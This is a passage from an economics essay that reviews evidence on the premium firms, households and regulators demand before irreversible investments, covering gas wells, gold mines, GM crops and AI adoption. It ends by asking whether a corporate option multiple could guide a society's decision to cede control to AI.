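Still, this is better evidence for the option explanation than anything in the surveys, because it uses a measure of how hard assets are to resell and follows the same firms as their risk changes. It suggests that some managers demand higher returns when they are less certain about an investment they can't undo.

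The test cannot show how much of the average wedge is due to irreversibility, because the equation gives each firm its own constant. Suppose the pipeline company normally has a wedge of 3 points and raises it to 4 when its market becomes more volatile, while the trucking company stays at 3 throughout. The test attributes the extra point to irreversibility. The pipeline company's original 3 points might be entirely a premium for pipes it can never sell, or entirely a habit left over from the 1990s. In both cases they are included in the constant, so the coefficient is the same.

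## Observed choices and experiments: whether people wait as the theory says

Earnings calls don't provide enough detail to measure the premium for irreversibility directly. A researcher has to know what a project cost, what it was worth on the day the firm committed, and whether the firm could have waited. Oil, gas and metals companies come closest to revealing this information. Their products trade at public prices, options on those prices show how uncertain traders are about future prices, and regulators often record the date on which work began.

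Research on these companies gives fairly good evidence that uncertainty usually delays investment, but much less evidence about the size of the option multiple.

### Whether uncertainty delays investment

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, modeled a firm that chooses when to drill for oil and calculated how strongly it should react when it expects the oil price to become more volatile. Actual drilling in Texas reacted by about that much. Traders' expectations of volatility, taken from the options market, explained drilling better than past volatility did, so the firms seem to have been looking ahead, as the theory requires.

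The size of the reaction matters because its direction has another possible explanation. If volatile prices lead investors to demand a higher return, a firm will drill less even if it has no option to wait. Only by coincidence would that effect be as large as the one option theory predicts. However, like Gormsen and Huber's test, the result does not show how large the firms' usual margin was.

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, studied the closing and reopening of gold mines. An owner can reverse either decision, but both closing and reopening cost money. When the gold price falls, the owner should therefore put up with some losses before closing the mine, and then wait for a comfortably high price before reopening it. The more volatile the price, the more patient the owner should be in both cases.

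The study covered 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. As the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few of these mines reopened. Among mines that closed at some point, those already shut were almost certain to stay shut at $250 an ounce, while those still open had some chance of staying open even at $150.

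This inertia doesn't prove that owners valued the option to wait, because an owner who ignored uncertainty and compared expected losses with the cost of closing would also be slow to act. Moel and Tufano therefore treated the effect of volatility as the real test. Open mines were more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, an effect that was statistically significant at the 10% level or better in all but one version of the analysis. Closed mines seemed less likely to reopen when the price was more volatile, but that estimate was not significant. The sample contained only ten reopenings for economic reasons, so even a large effect would have been hard to detect.

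Owners also considered how well their other mines were doing, a factor the standard option model does not include. Because nobody could observe the prices at which owners had planned to close or reopen, we can't tell from the study how large a margin they required.

*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2019) uses better data on natural gas wells in Oklahoma, where lease terms come close to creating a textbook option. A company's first well on a square mile of land secures its right to drill there for as long as that well keeps producing, which can be 20 to 40 years. The company can add more wells whenever it likes. Each costs about $4.7 million to drill and frack, money the company can't get back.

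Between 2005 and 2016, 159 companies held 2,853 of these options and used 680 of them. When the expected volatility of gas prices rose by one standard deviation, a company became 14% less likely to drill in any given month. A one-standard-deviation rise in the gas price itself made drilling 26% more likely. The volatility result is a little fragile, because the estimate stays in the same range but is no longer statistically significant in versions of the analysis that isolate the influence of neighbouring companies.

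Copper mining is an exception. Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment there and lowered the price needed to trigger it at many mines. The reason may be the construction lag that Bar-Ilan and Strange modelled, since a copper mine takes years to build, while a gas company can drill and frack a well within weeks.

### How large a margin firms wait for

The Oklahoma wells also allow a direct estimate of the multiple. Décaire and colleagues calculated each well's value from gas futures prices, the output of the first well on the same land, and a 10% discount rate. When a company drilled, the average well was worth $6.66 million, $1.92 million more than its cost of about $4.74 million, so companies were drilling at about 1.4 times cost. Under the standard option formula, the average threshold for drilling was $7.08 million, or about 1.5 times cost.

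So these companies demanded a margin of roughly 40% when they should have demanded roughly 50%. That is closer than one might expect from managers who may never have seen the formula. Both margins are well below the 100% implied by the familiar factor of two. The formula gives a lower multiple here partly because Décaire and colleagues assume no growth in the gas price, so a company that waits gives up the full 10% yearly return.

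A shortage of rigs or crews can also produce a margin of 40%. A company without enough of them will drill its best sites first, and those sites will be worth well over their cost whether or not the company values waiting. Décaire and colleagues find strong signs of this. A site that ranked one standard deviation higher among a company's own prospects was 66–85% more likely to be drilled. Some of the margin may therefore reflect scarce equipment and staff, which Jagannathan and colleagues suggested as a reason for high hurdle rates.

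Most of the wells were worth less than the formula's threshold when the company drilled. The median shortfall was $0.87 million, about twice the average shortfall, so a minority of wells must have been far above the threshold. For example, a site may be well past the threshold from the start if the company's first well turns out to be very productive.

The estimates have also changed a good deal between versions of the research. A 2017 draft of *Real Option Exercise* covered 819 options in a single gas field. When the company drilled, the average well was worth only $1.25 million more than its cost of about $4.8 million, a multiple of 1.26. The draft concluded that companies were giving up 52% of the option's value by drilling too early, with a range of 32.5% to 76.2% depending on the assumptions.

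The companies in the draft tended to drill once a well's internal rate of return reached 18%. This is similar to an ordinary corporate hurdle rate, but it implies a small premium because a gas well's output falls quickly. If output falls by 27% a year, the average in the later version, the formula from the theory section gives a premium of (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.10 + 0.27), or about 22% of the cost.

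### What the neighbours knew

Companies in Oklahoma may seem to have drilled hastily partly because they knew things outsiders couldn't see. When one company drills, its neighbours learn how deep the gas lies and, from public filings, which fracking chemicals and techniques the company used. A one-standard-deviation increase in drilling by neighbours made a company 11% to 38% more likely to drill.

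Companies might appear to respond to their neighbours' drilling only because they share the same good rock. To rule this out, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that companies rank their prospects. Suppose two companies each own a site next to yours, and the two sites are equally good. One company has four better sites elsewhere and will leave the site next to yours for later. The other has no better site, so it is more likely to drill soon, for reasons that have nothing to do with your land. Neighbours' drilling still had an effect when the researchers relied on differences of this kind, and companies responded most strongly to very experienced neighbours.

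Wells with active neighbours also produced more gas than the first well on the site would have suggested. Accounting for this raised the forecast for such a well by about 14%. For a well worth $6.66 million, that would add almost $1 million and raise its value above the $7.08 million threshold. Among wells where a neighbour had already drilled, the share that seemed premature fell from 57% to 44%.

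This complicates inferring a premium from behaviour. The companies' same decisions looked more patient once the researchers assumed they knew what their neighbours had found. Any estimate of how much people demand before an irreversible step therefore depends on what the researcher thinks they expected to gain.

It also shows that some of the value of waiting depends on others going first. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, a later study of similar wells, points out that a gas company gains little by drilling first and can learn from the company that does. But if every company waits, none of them learns anything about the rock, and the delay is wasted.

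### Why land prices say little about the multiple

Researchers can also look for the option to wait in property prices, because a buyer of empty land also buys the right to choose when to build. Laura Quigg's 1993 study of about 2,700 land sales in Seattle in the late 1970s found that this option accounted for about 6% of the land's value on average.

The 6% figure for property measures the share of the land's value that comes from being able to wait, not the right premium for irreversibility. Suppose a building costs $1 million to put up, and the owner should wait until it would be worth $2 million. If it would be worth $1.6 million today, the owner could make $600,000 by building at once. The standard formula values the land at $640,000, so waiting accounts for $40,000, or about 6% of the land's value. Waiting would also account for about 6% if the owner should build at $1.33 million and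 the building would be worth $1.22 million today.

The 6% therefore fits a multiple of either 2 or 1.33. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how close each owner was to building, because waiting adds nothing to the land's value for an owner who is about to build, however large the multiple is.

Quigg's result is better evidence that buyers pay something for flexibility, though even this may not hold everywhere. In *Empirical estimation of the option premium for residential redevelopment*, Clapp, Bardos and Wong studied more than 162,000 property sales in 53 Connecticut towns between 1994 and 2007. They found that the option to redevelop had a significantly positive value in about 20% of the towns, which they call a conservative estimate.

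### The dispute over energy-saving equipment

Economists have long debated why households don't buy more energy-efficient equipment, and some have tried to explain the high return households require by the irreversibility of the purchase. This explanation is a useful test of the calibration argument because it relies on the same inference, applied to households instead of companies.

Suppose an efficient air conditioner costs $100 more than an ordinary one and will cut electricity bills by $25 a year for ten years. A household that buys the ordinary model seems to be turning down a return of about 21% a year, so it might discount future savings at an even higher rate. Jerry Hausman used this kind of reasoning in a 1979 study of room air conditioner purchases and found that households behaved as if they had a discount rate of about 20%, well above what most of them could have earned on savings.

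Metcalf and Hassett (1993), in *Energy Conservation Investment*, argued that such households might be rational. Money spent on insulation or an efficient boiler is mostly sunk, and future energy prices are uncertain. Their simulations suggested that these two facts justified a hurdle rate about four times the standard rate. With a standard rate of 5%, the hurdle rate would be 20%, which is what Hausman had found.

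In a 1995 reply, Alan Sanstad, Carl Blumstein and Steven Stoft used Hassett and Metcalf's own model and data and concluded that the option value was much too small to explain what households did.

The standard option formula shows what a fourfold hurdle rate would require. The table assumes a 5% discount rate, savings with no expected growth, and an improvement that lasts indefinitely, as insulation nearly does. For comparison, it includes markets with similar volatility in the years before Décaire and colleagues' 2017 draft. The draft's monthly figures convert to annual volatility of about 10% for the S&P 500 share index, 29% for oil and 39% for natural gas.

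| Volatility of savings | Market with similar volatility | Option multiple | Hurdle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | S&P 500 | 1.37 | 6.9% |
| 20% | – | 1.86 | 9.3% |
| 30% | Oil | 2.50 | 12.5% |
| 40% | Natural gas | 3.30 | 16.5% |
| 47% | – | 4.00 | 20.0% |

To justify a 20% hurdle rate, the yearly savings would have to be more volatile than the wholesale price of natural gas. Household bills are usually much steadier, because they also cover pipes, wires and administration. Expected growth in energy prices isn't enough to justify a 20% rate either. If savings have a volatility of 20% and the household expects them to grow by 3% a year, the multiple rises to 3.85, but the hurdle rate only reaches 10.7%.

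Households might also wait because they expect better or cheaper equipment. Ansar and Sparks (2009), in *The experience curve, option value, and the energy paradox*, add this reason to irreversibility and uncertainty. By waiting a year, a household loses a year of savings but earns interest on its money and pays a lower price. If nothing is uncertain, interest is 5% and the price falls by 3% a year, it should buy once the yearly savings reach 8% of the price. For falling prices alone to explain a 20% hurdle rate, the price would have to fall by 15% a year. That might be realistic for a new technology such as solar panels at certain times, but hardly for insulation.

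The option explanation initially looks much better for equipment that wears out. The table's multiple for 20% volatility is 1.86. To reach it, an air conditioner that lasts ten years would have to earn about 20% a year, which is almost exactly Hausman's figure.

But the formula assumes that the household can wait. A household choosing between two air conditioners in a shop has usually decided to buy one of them. It can't buy the ordinary model now and add the efficiency later, and buying the ordinary model commits it to years of higher bills. Since neither choice keeps its options open, this is close to a now-or-never decision, and there should be almost no premium.

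Hausman's implied discount rates also fell with income, from about 90% for the poorest households to about 5% for the richest. Option theory doesn't explain this difference, because rich and poor households in the same city face much the same uncertainty about electricity prices and find an air conditioner equally hard to return. Poor households have much more trouble finding another $100, so those that buy the cheaper model may just be short of cash.

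Sanstad and colleagues therefore seem to have the better argument. Irreversibility probably explains part of the delay in some long-lived home improvements, but it is a poor explanation of the 20% rate that Hausman inferred. The option formula could still easily reproduce that rate, assuming a ten-year life and 20% volatility. One can see that the rate probably measured something else only by looking at the circumstances of the purchase and the buyers' incomes.

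The mistake would affect policy. Metcalf and Hassett concluded that tax subsidies for efficient equipment were likely to do little, and that efficiency standards or energy taxes would work better. However, if poor households don't buy the equipment because they lack cash, a loan or a rebate at purchase might help a great deal.

The underlying disagreement is about whether to assume that people know what they are doing. Sanstad and Howarth, in *Consumer Rationality and Energy Efficiency*, say that economists typically treat rationality as an axiom, so a puzzling energy decision must make sense once it is analysed correctly. The calibration argument needs a similar assumption about managers and their hurdle rates.

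### Learning to wait in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by setting the cost, the volatility and the risk of losing the opportunity, so they know the optimal threshold exactly. Their subjects also don't have to satisfy a head office or work around a shortage of engineers.

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) asked people to decide when to pay a fixed cost for a project whose value kept rising and falling. The opportunity could expire. The best policy was to invest once the value reached (1 + w) times the cost, where w is the irreversibility premium as a fraction of the cost. The task had four versions, one with a low optimal premium, two with medium premiums and one with a high premium.

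In the low-premium version, people invested at close to the optimal value on average. In the other three, they invested too early, though they waited for higher values where the optimal premium was higher. By the last block of 20 rounds, their thresholds had moved close to the optimum.

In *Preemption Games*, a 2010 follow-up by the same researchers, several people competed for one opportunity and only the first to invest got anything. Competition drastically lowered the value at which the first person invested, as the theory predicts. Changes in how the value moved over time made little difference, although they had mattered when people invested alone.

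These results support the theory, but they give less support to using experienced people's premiums as a guide for other decisions. The subjects did not start with a correct sense of how much extra to demand, and their early choices in the high-premium version implied a premium that was too small. What they eventually learned was specific to the version they played, so a person trained in the low-premium task would have had the wrong figure for the high-premium one.

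A simple example helps show how much practice this kind of learning takes. Suppose a project costs $100 and is now worth $100, and the best policy is to invest when its value reaches $200. The only drawback of waiting is that the opportunity may vanish. A cautious beginner invests at $150 and makes $50. From $150, the chance of reaching $200 before the opportunity vanishes is (150/200)², or about 56%. By waiting, the beginner would have made an extra $50 in 56% of cases and lost the original $50 gain in the other 44%.

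Waiting is better on average, but it would often look like a mistake. Even if the beginner could always see what would have happened at $200, they would need about 570 rounds to distinguish the advantage of waiting from luck, by the usual test of two standard errors. Someone who invests at $110 is making a worse mistake, and would need only about 26 rounds to detect it.

People may learn faster than this if they also reason about the task while watching the results. Still, the calculation suggests that people will learn from experience to correct large errors long before moderate ones, which McDonald found cost little.

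Businesses rarely get hundreds of rounds. In the Oklahoma data, 159 companies made 680 decisions to drill additional wells on a site, an average of about four each over twelve years. They could also learn from their neighbours and from drilling elsewhere, since gas wells are similar enough for those lessons to carry over. This may be why their margins were not far from the optimum. A company that builds one steel plant in a generation has much less experience to learn from, and people deciding whether to cede control to AI would have none from earlier rounds.

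## Models that set a premium for adopting a new technology: modified crops and AI

People who can't learn the right premium from experience can still try to calculate one. European economists did this in the early 2000s for genetically modified crops, which many people feared would be impossible to withdraw once they had spread. Their work is probably the closest public precedent for a premium on ceding control to AI, because it applies the corporate formula to a whole society's decision about harms that have no market price.

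### One euro per household

In 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (2002; journal version 2004), Demont, Wesseler and Tollens asked whether this was right for sugar beet engineered to survive a herbicide. Sugar beet competes so poorly with weeds that a farmer who does not control them can lose the whole crop. With the modified beet, farmers could replace a mixture of herbicides with a single one that kills nearly all other plants.

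If the EU approved the beet and later withdrew its approval, farmers could go back to ordinary beet, so their gains would be reversible. The harm might be irreversible, because pollen could carry the resistance gene to wild relatives of the beet, whose offspring could invade farmland, and some wild species might disappear.

The EU could lift its ban at almost any time, so by approving the beet it would give up an option to wait. The standard rule is to act once the benefits reach the option multiple times the irreversible cost. But nobody knew the irreversible cost. Demont and colleagues therefore turned the rule around and calculated how large that cost could be before approval became a mistake:

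largest tolerable irreversible cost = reversible benefits / option multiple + irreversible benefits

The last term accounts for the permanent harm that refusing a technology can also do. Farmers who spray less and drive their tractors less release less pesticide and carbon dioxide. In a later chapter, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens show that a euro of irreversible benefit cancels a euro of irreversible cost. If the irreversible benefits are larger, waiting avoids no loss, so uncertainty is no reason to delay.

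To estimate the reversible benefits, they simulated the European sugar market. They assumed that farmers would adopt the beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted similar soybeans, until it covered 75% of the land. The reversible benefits averaged €199 per hectare a year. The irreversible benefits came to only €1.59, partly because they used a cautious figure of €0.69 for the harm done by each kilogram of pesticide.

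They also needed the volatility of the benefits. No European farmer had grown the modified beet commercially, so there was no record of its profits. Instead, they used the gross margins (sales minus the costs that vary with output) of ordinary sugar beet from 1973 to 1995. They reasoned that farmers have been improving their weed control for as long as they have grown beet, and that the modified variety continues this improvement. They estimated the growth and volatility of these margins in each country, then applied the formula with an interest rate of 4.5% and a required return of 10.5%.

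Demont and colleagues call the resulting option multiple a "hurdle rate", although it is a ratio of benefits to costs, not a rate of return. The table shows the multiple for several countries.

| Area | Reversible benefits (€ per hectare a year) | Option multiple | Largest tolerable irreversible cost (€ per hectare a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 179 | 1.25 | 145 |
| United Kingdom | 127 | 1.76 | 74 |
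| Spain | 252 | 2.10 | 121 |
| Finland | 251 | 3.69 | 69 |
| EU, average of national multiples | 199 | 1.67 | 121 |
| EU, margins pooled first | 199 | 1.04 | 192 |

For the EU as a whole, they preferred the average of the national multiples, weighted by each country's beet area. The calculation is then 199 / 1.67 + 1.59 = 121. Over all the land that would grow the beet, this is €103 million a year, or €0.69 per household, which they round to €1. The EU was right to wait if the average household would put a higher price than that on the permanent damage. Waiting cost farmers about €169 million a year.

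The option multiple barely affects this answer. A multiple of 1, which ignores the option to wait, would put the limit at about €1.14 per household, so the premium for irreversibility changes the decision only if households value the damage at between €0.69 and €1.14 a year. With or without the premium, someone who thinks they would pay €5 a year to avoid the damage should favour the ban, and someone who thinks they would pay 10 cents should oppose it.

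Nobody had measured what households would pay, so the same result supported opposite conclusions. In 2002, Demont and colleagues doubted that people would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than €1 a year, which favoured the ban. In the later chapter, they pointed out that €121 is 76 times the estimated irreversible benefits and found it hard to believe that the irreversible costs could be so much larger, which favoured approval. But the comparison is weak because the benefits come from spraying less and the feared costs come from genes spreading through wild plants, so the size of the benefits is little evidence of the size of the costs.

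### Farm incomes as a stand-in for ecological risk

For the same benefits, the table would allow almost three times as much damage to a hectare in Finland with the French multiple of 1.25 as with the Finnish multiple of 3.69. The multiples differ because Finnish beet farmers had less predictable incomes, not because of Finnish wildlife. If margins had no expected growth, the French multiple would correspond to a volatility of about 19% and the Finnish one to about 71%.

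The two figures for the EU have a similar explanation. Demont and colleagues got a multiple of 1.04 when they added up all the countries' margins before measuring volatility, because good years in one country offset bad years in another. They considered 1.67 more realistic because EU decisions depend on the votes of separate countries. But having more governments vote does not make Europe's total gain from the beet more volatile. Pooling the margins also raises the tolerable damage from €103 million to €163 million a year, even though it provides no new information about the damage.

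The main objection to the method is that its multiple reflects how much farmers' profits might change while the EU waits, whereas most people who wanted to wait hoped to find out whether the crop would harm the environment. Demont and colleagues treat the irreversible costs as known, although they acknowledge that these costs are highly uncertain. Solving for the largest tolerable cost lets them avoid estimating the actual cost, but it leaves out the value of learning what that cost is.

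The value of waiting to learn about the damage can be large. Suppose farmers' gains from a crop are worth €200 per hectare in total and never fluctuate, while the permanent damage will turn out to be either €20 or €300, with equal probability. The average damage is €160, so approving the crop now is worth €40. If researchers could establish the damage within seven years, the EU could wait and approve the crop only if the damage was €20. That would be worth 0.5 × (200 − 20) = €90 in seven years' time, or about €45 today at a discount rate of 10.5%. This is more than €40, so the EU should wait. But if farm incomes never fluctuate, the option multiple is exactly 1, and anyone relying on it would approve the crop at once.

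In *Multi-Attribute Modelling of Economic and Ecological Impacts of Agricultural Innovations*, Scatasta, Wesseler and colleagues infer the multiple from past farm income, on the stated assumption that modified crops are "normal technological change". For insect-resistant corn in France, they get a multiple of only 1.14, so benefits of €204 per hectare a year would justify approval as long as the irreversible cost was no more than €179. The assumption is reasonable if the new crop is like a better tractor, but the critics' point was that it might not be.

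Ecological damage may also follow a quite different pattern from farm income. Most plant species introduced to a new area do little harm, but a few become invasive. Aslaksen and Myhr (2006), in *The worth of a wildflower*, cite an estimate that invasive species cost the United States more than $138 billion a year in damage and control, and note that scientists are poor at predicting which species will spread. Data from two decades of ordinary harvests provide no information about such rare events. Aslaksen and Myhr also object to treating damage to nature as something money can make up for, since some of what people value in nature is irreplaceable, and using a larger multiple would not resolve that objection.

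Biologists made a related criticism. Chris Gilligan, a plant scientist at Cambridge, pointed out that genes may spread to wild plants without persisting, and that pests may become resistant to a modified crop and later lose their resistance. So both the biology and the prices are uncertain. Wesseler (2002) responded in *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* by testing how much the answer depends on the kind of random process assumed.

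Wesseler used the example of weedkiller-resistant rapeseed, with the net irreversible cost set to 1 for simplicity and current benefits of 1.32, and estimated two models from returns on French rapeseed from 1970 to 1995. If changes in returns are permanent, as the standard model assumes, the benefits have to reach 2.43, so the EU should wait. If returns tend to go back to a normal level, they only have to reach 1.30, so the EU should approve the crop. Statistical tests often cannot settle which assumption is right, because the result depends on the years chosen.

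Wesseler then combined the two processes in one calculation and got a threshold of 1.31, just low enough for approval. Wesseler concludes that scientific uncertainty matters less than one might expect. But all the figures come from French farmers' earnings, so they show how much the result depends on the behaviour of farm returns, not whether a gene will persist in the wild.

Resistance that fades, as in Gilligan's example, may still count as irreversible. Demont and colleagues argue in their chapter that a change can be biologically reversible but economically irreversible. If insects become resistant to a crop for three years and then lose that resistance, farmers still can't recover what they lost in those years. By this definition, an irreversible cost doesn't have to last forever, and the premium applies to the part of the loss that can't be recovered.

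Later work moved the uncertainty to the costs. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) studied Golden Rice, a vitamin A-enriched variety that had existed since early 2000 but no country had introduced. Their model includes uncertainty about the costs that governments perceive and the arrival of new information. They reason that governments must perceive extra costs large enough to outweigh the health benefits, because the delay would otherwise make no sense.

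This inference has the same weakness as reading a premium from corporate hurdle rates, since a government may delay because it fears protesters rather than an irreversible mistake. Delay is also harder to treat as the safe choice here, because it can cause irreversible harm too, such as a child going blind from vitamin A deficiency while officials gather evidence.

### When a firm should adopt AI

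A company that installs an AI system pays for integration, new controls and retraining, and cannot recover the money if a much better system appears a year later. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and notes that the subject could affect Omega's investments. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

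In one case, full deployment costs 2 units of money. Before this cost, a firm's profit from AI in each period is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. The firm's skill starts at 0.8. The quality of AI is 1 today and uncertain next period, with an average of 1.8. Money received next period is worth 95% as much as money received now.

If the firm deploys now, it earns 0.8 immediately and its skill rises to 1 through practice, but its system is tied to today's models and will capture only 20% of the expected improvement. Next period's profit averages 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is worth 1.10 today. Adding the immediate 0.8 and subtracting the cost of 2 leaves a loss of about 0.10.

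If the firm waits, it will see how good AI has become and deploy only if that is profitable. Waiting is worth just 0.014, since the chance that the firm will deploy is about 5%. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing by itself, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2. This raises the chance that deployment will be worthwhile to about 57%. The firm should run the pilot because it is worth 0.117 after its cost, which is more than waiting is worth.

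The answer changes if the firm can build a modular system, one that lets it swap in better models later without paying for integration again. Tewari derives how much of the expected improvement a system must capture before deploying now is best:

required share = (value of the best alternative − value of deploying a system that captures none of the improvement) / value of capturing all of it

In this case, the best alternative is the pilot, worth 0.117. Deploying a system that captured none of the improvement would lose 0.25, and capturing all of it would add 0.76 to that result. To match the pilot, the system must therefore capture (0.117 + 0.25) / 0.76, or about 48%, of the improvement. The required share would be about 33% if deploying only had to break even, and about 35% if the firm could wait but not run a pilot, so the pilot raises the requirement much more than the option to wait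 does.

One can also express this threshold as a ratio of benefits to irreversible cost. At a share of 48%, deployment brings benefits of 2.117 for a cost of 2, a ratio of 1.06. If AI is instead likely to reach an average quality of 2.4, the pilot is worth 0.726 and the ratio rises to 1.36. The firm should therefore ask for a larger premium when it expects faster progress, even though the cost is equally irreversible. With two periods, the ratio depends heavily on how good the alternatives are, and neither ratio here is near two.

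Tewari also adds modularity to the standard model of continuous change, so that a modular system costs less to commit to and earns more from any given quality of AI. With Tewari's settings, a fully modular system is worth deploying once AI quality reaches about 41% of the level that a non-modular system would need. The option multiple is the same for both. A firm that makes its AI system easier to upgrade can therefore deploy it much earlier while still requiring the same ratio of benefits to irreversible cost.

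The model leaves out rivals, except to show that a fixed cost of entering the market late makes early deployment more attractive. It also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much skill a pilot will produce. In practice, a firm may run a pilot mainly to find out whether AI can do the job.

Tewari, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. They interpret the cut as firms choosing to wait because they were unsure how the technology would change the returns on their investments. The irreversible step here is the investment, and a firm that delays it loses whatever it would have earned.

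This evidence comes from real firms, but it concerns whether they delayed and gives no option multiple. It could also have another explanation. A company that expects AI to replace some of its staff may need fewer offices and computers, and so would cut investment even if it could resell everything at full price. A stronger test would check whether exposed firms made larger cuts in assets that are hard to resell, much as Gormsen and Huber did for hurdle rates.

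### When a society should adopt AI

For a society, becoming unable to stop using a harmful technology is a greater danger than wasting its integration costs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new, faster-improving one. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which some sectors may be unable to return to the old one.

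The formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the most harm that a sector could risk and still be right to adopt. It balances two quantities:

this year's gain from adopting = this year's chance of being trapped × the loss from being trapped

Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology, and its output grows by 1% a year. With the new technology, it would produce $125 million a year, and output would grow by 3%. Society discounts the future at 5% a year. People think there is a 50% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and after half of such disasters the sector will be unable to return to the old technology. The chance of being trapped this year is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

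Adopting gains $25 million this year, so the sector should adopt if being trapped would cost less than 25 / 0.005 = $5,000 million. Going back to the old technology forever would be worth 100 / (0.05 − 0.01) = $2,500 million, so at that threshold being trapped with the new technology is worth minus $2,500 million. If the harm grows along with the technology's productivity, it would start at $175 million a year, or 1.4 times what the sector produces.

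If the new technology would improve by 4% a year instead of 3%, the limit falls to $150 million, because the harm to a trapped sector would grow faster. Sectors with potential harm between $150 million and $175 million should then hold back. This illustrates one of Acemoglu and Lensman's main results, that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly when potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

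This calculation includes no option multiple. A sector can switch back freely until a disaster happens, so adopting today does not use up the option to wait. Irreversibility matters only through the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster, which society should count in full but need not multiply. A model in which society lost the ability to switch back at adoption, rather than after a disaster, would require an additional premium.

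In this model, people learn from each year without a disaster that the technology is a little less likely to be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and then faster. But this learning can be very slow. With the numbers above, 35 years without a disaster would reduce the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50% to only about 33%. Every sector that waits forgoes the extra production the technology would bring.

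In the appendix formula, people's beliefs also change at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. If some harms become visible only when people use the technology, a ban would prevent society from learning about them. Limited early use would then be more valuable, provided it did not itself create the trap.

Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that private firms will adopt inefficiently if they do not bear all the damage they might cause. Quartz, a business news site, reported their tentative view that slower deployment is probably better, and that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Using the formula requires estimates of the probability of disaster and the probability of being trapped afterwards. For advanced AI, there is no record of comparable disasters on which to base either estimate, so the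 amount of caution the formula implies depends largely on the values chosen.

### When a developer should release a new model

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models an AI company that can improve its product with a cheap, easily reversible patch or with a more expensive change that is harder to reverse, such as a new underlying model. Waiting lets the company see how its product and reputation develop, but customers may take longer to trust the product enough to adopt it. The company should make small patches often and large changes rarely, with a separate threshold for each.

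Buhai, Tewari, and Acemoglu and Lensman all derive their thresholds from the costs and uncertainties of the decision itself, not from a corporate hurdle rate or an assumed multiple of two. Buhai proposes ways to test the theory with companies' release notes and published evaluations, but has not estimated a premium from them.

The company in this model also decides how often to publish information about performance and safety. Buhai predicts that it will stop publishing for a short time just before a major release and then publish a great deal at once. If AI companies behave like this, customers and regulators who are waiting for more evidence will get the least shortly before the changes that are hardest to undo.

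## Applying a corporate multiple to ceding control to AI

A government deciding whether to let AI systems run part of the economy permanently could estimate every input to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, or it could borrow a margin of safety from people who regularly make irreversible choices. *Metis AI* (2026) takes a step towards the second approach. It draws on Dixit and Pindyck's option theory and Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, and concludes that rational action under irreversibility requires a "substantially elevated threshold", which a corporate multiple would quantify.

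### The best case for the yardstick

Managers are among the few people who regularly put a figure on caution about irreversible choices. They commit money they can't recover, and they usually find out within a few years whether they were wrong. Where researchers can check their margins, the figures are plausible. The gas companies in Oklahoma drilled at about 1.4 times cost, when the option formula called for about 1.5. Nobody has comparable experience of ceding control to AI, so a figure from another field may be better than a guess.

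The corporate evidence also counts against a premium of zero. A society with no premium would hand over control as soon as the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. In McDonald's model, investing at exactly break-even is the worst choice a firm can make. The ideal multiples in his four standard cases are 1.32, 1.63, 2.00 and 2.96. A firm that applied a flat multiple of 2 would keep 57%, 94%, 100% and 92% of the option's value, respectively. Even with a multiple of 1.14, roughly what firms require of a ten-year project once they count all their overhead, it would keep between 30% and 80%. Someone who doesn't know which case applies would do better with almost any moderate premium than with none.

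Waiting too long also tends to do less harm than acting too soon, at least while the opportunity lasts. A society that cedes control too early may have no way to correct the mistake.

### How ceding control differs from building a factory

The firm in the widget example knows its factory will cost $1,600, whether widgets later sell for $300 or $100. Ceding control to AI might cost almost nothing to carry out, but people couldn't recover whatever they lost if AI systems used that control badly. The expected irreversible loss is therefore a probability multiplied by a harm, and people disagree about both. If two advisers assume the same harm but one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 20%, their estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 20 before either applies a multiple. Doubling the lower estimate still leaves it at a tenth of the higher one.

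The firm's loss is also limited. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's argument that a series of decisions is a real option only if its holder has a credible right to act later, a meaningful decision to make then, and a bounded downside. A firm that builds the widget factory can lose no more than it paid, and its shareholders can spread their risk by owning parts of a hundred other firms. People have no similar way to spread the risk of losing control over their own institutions.

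The size of the stake can justify a premium even when nobody can wait. Suppose someone values every doubling of their wealth equally and is considering a bet on a fair coin. To risk 1% of their wealth, they need a possible gain 1.01 times as large as the possible loss. To risk half of it, they need a gain twice as large, and to risk 90%, ten times as large. The standard option multiple omits this premium because diversified shareholders hardly need it. If a society used a corporate multiple, its premium would therefore cover only the loss of the option to wait, even with nearly everything at stake.

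Firms can also judge a hurdle rate by its average results. A rule that approves one disastrous plant in twenty may still make money overall because of the other nineteen. But people can cede control irreversibly only once, and if that goes badly, good results from other decisions may not make up for it.

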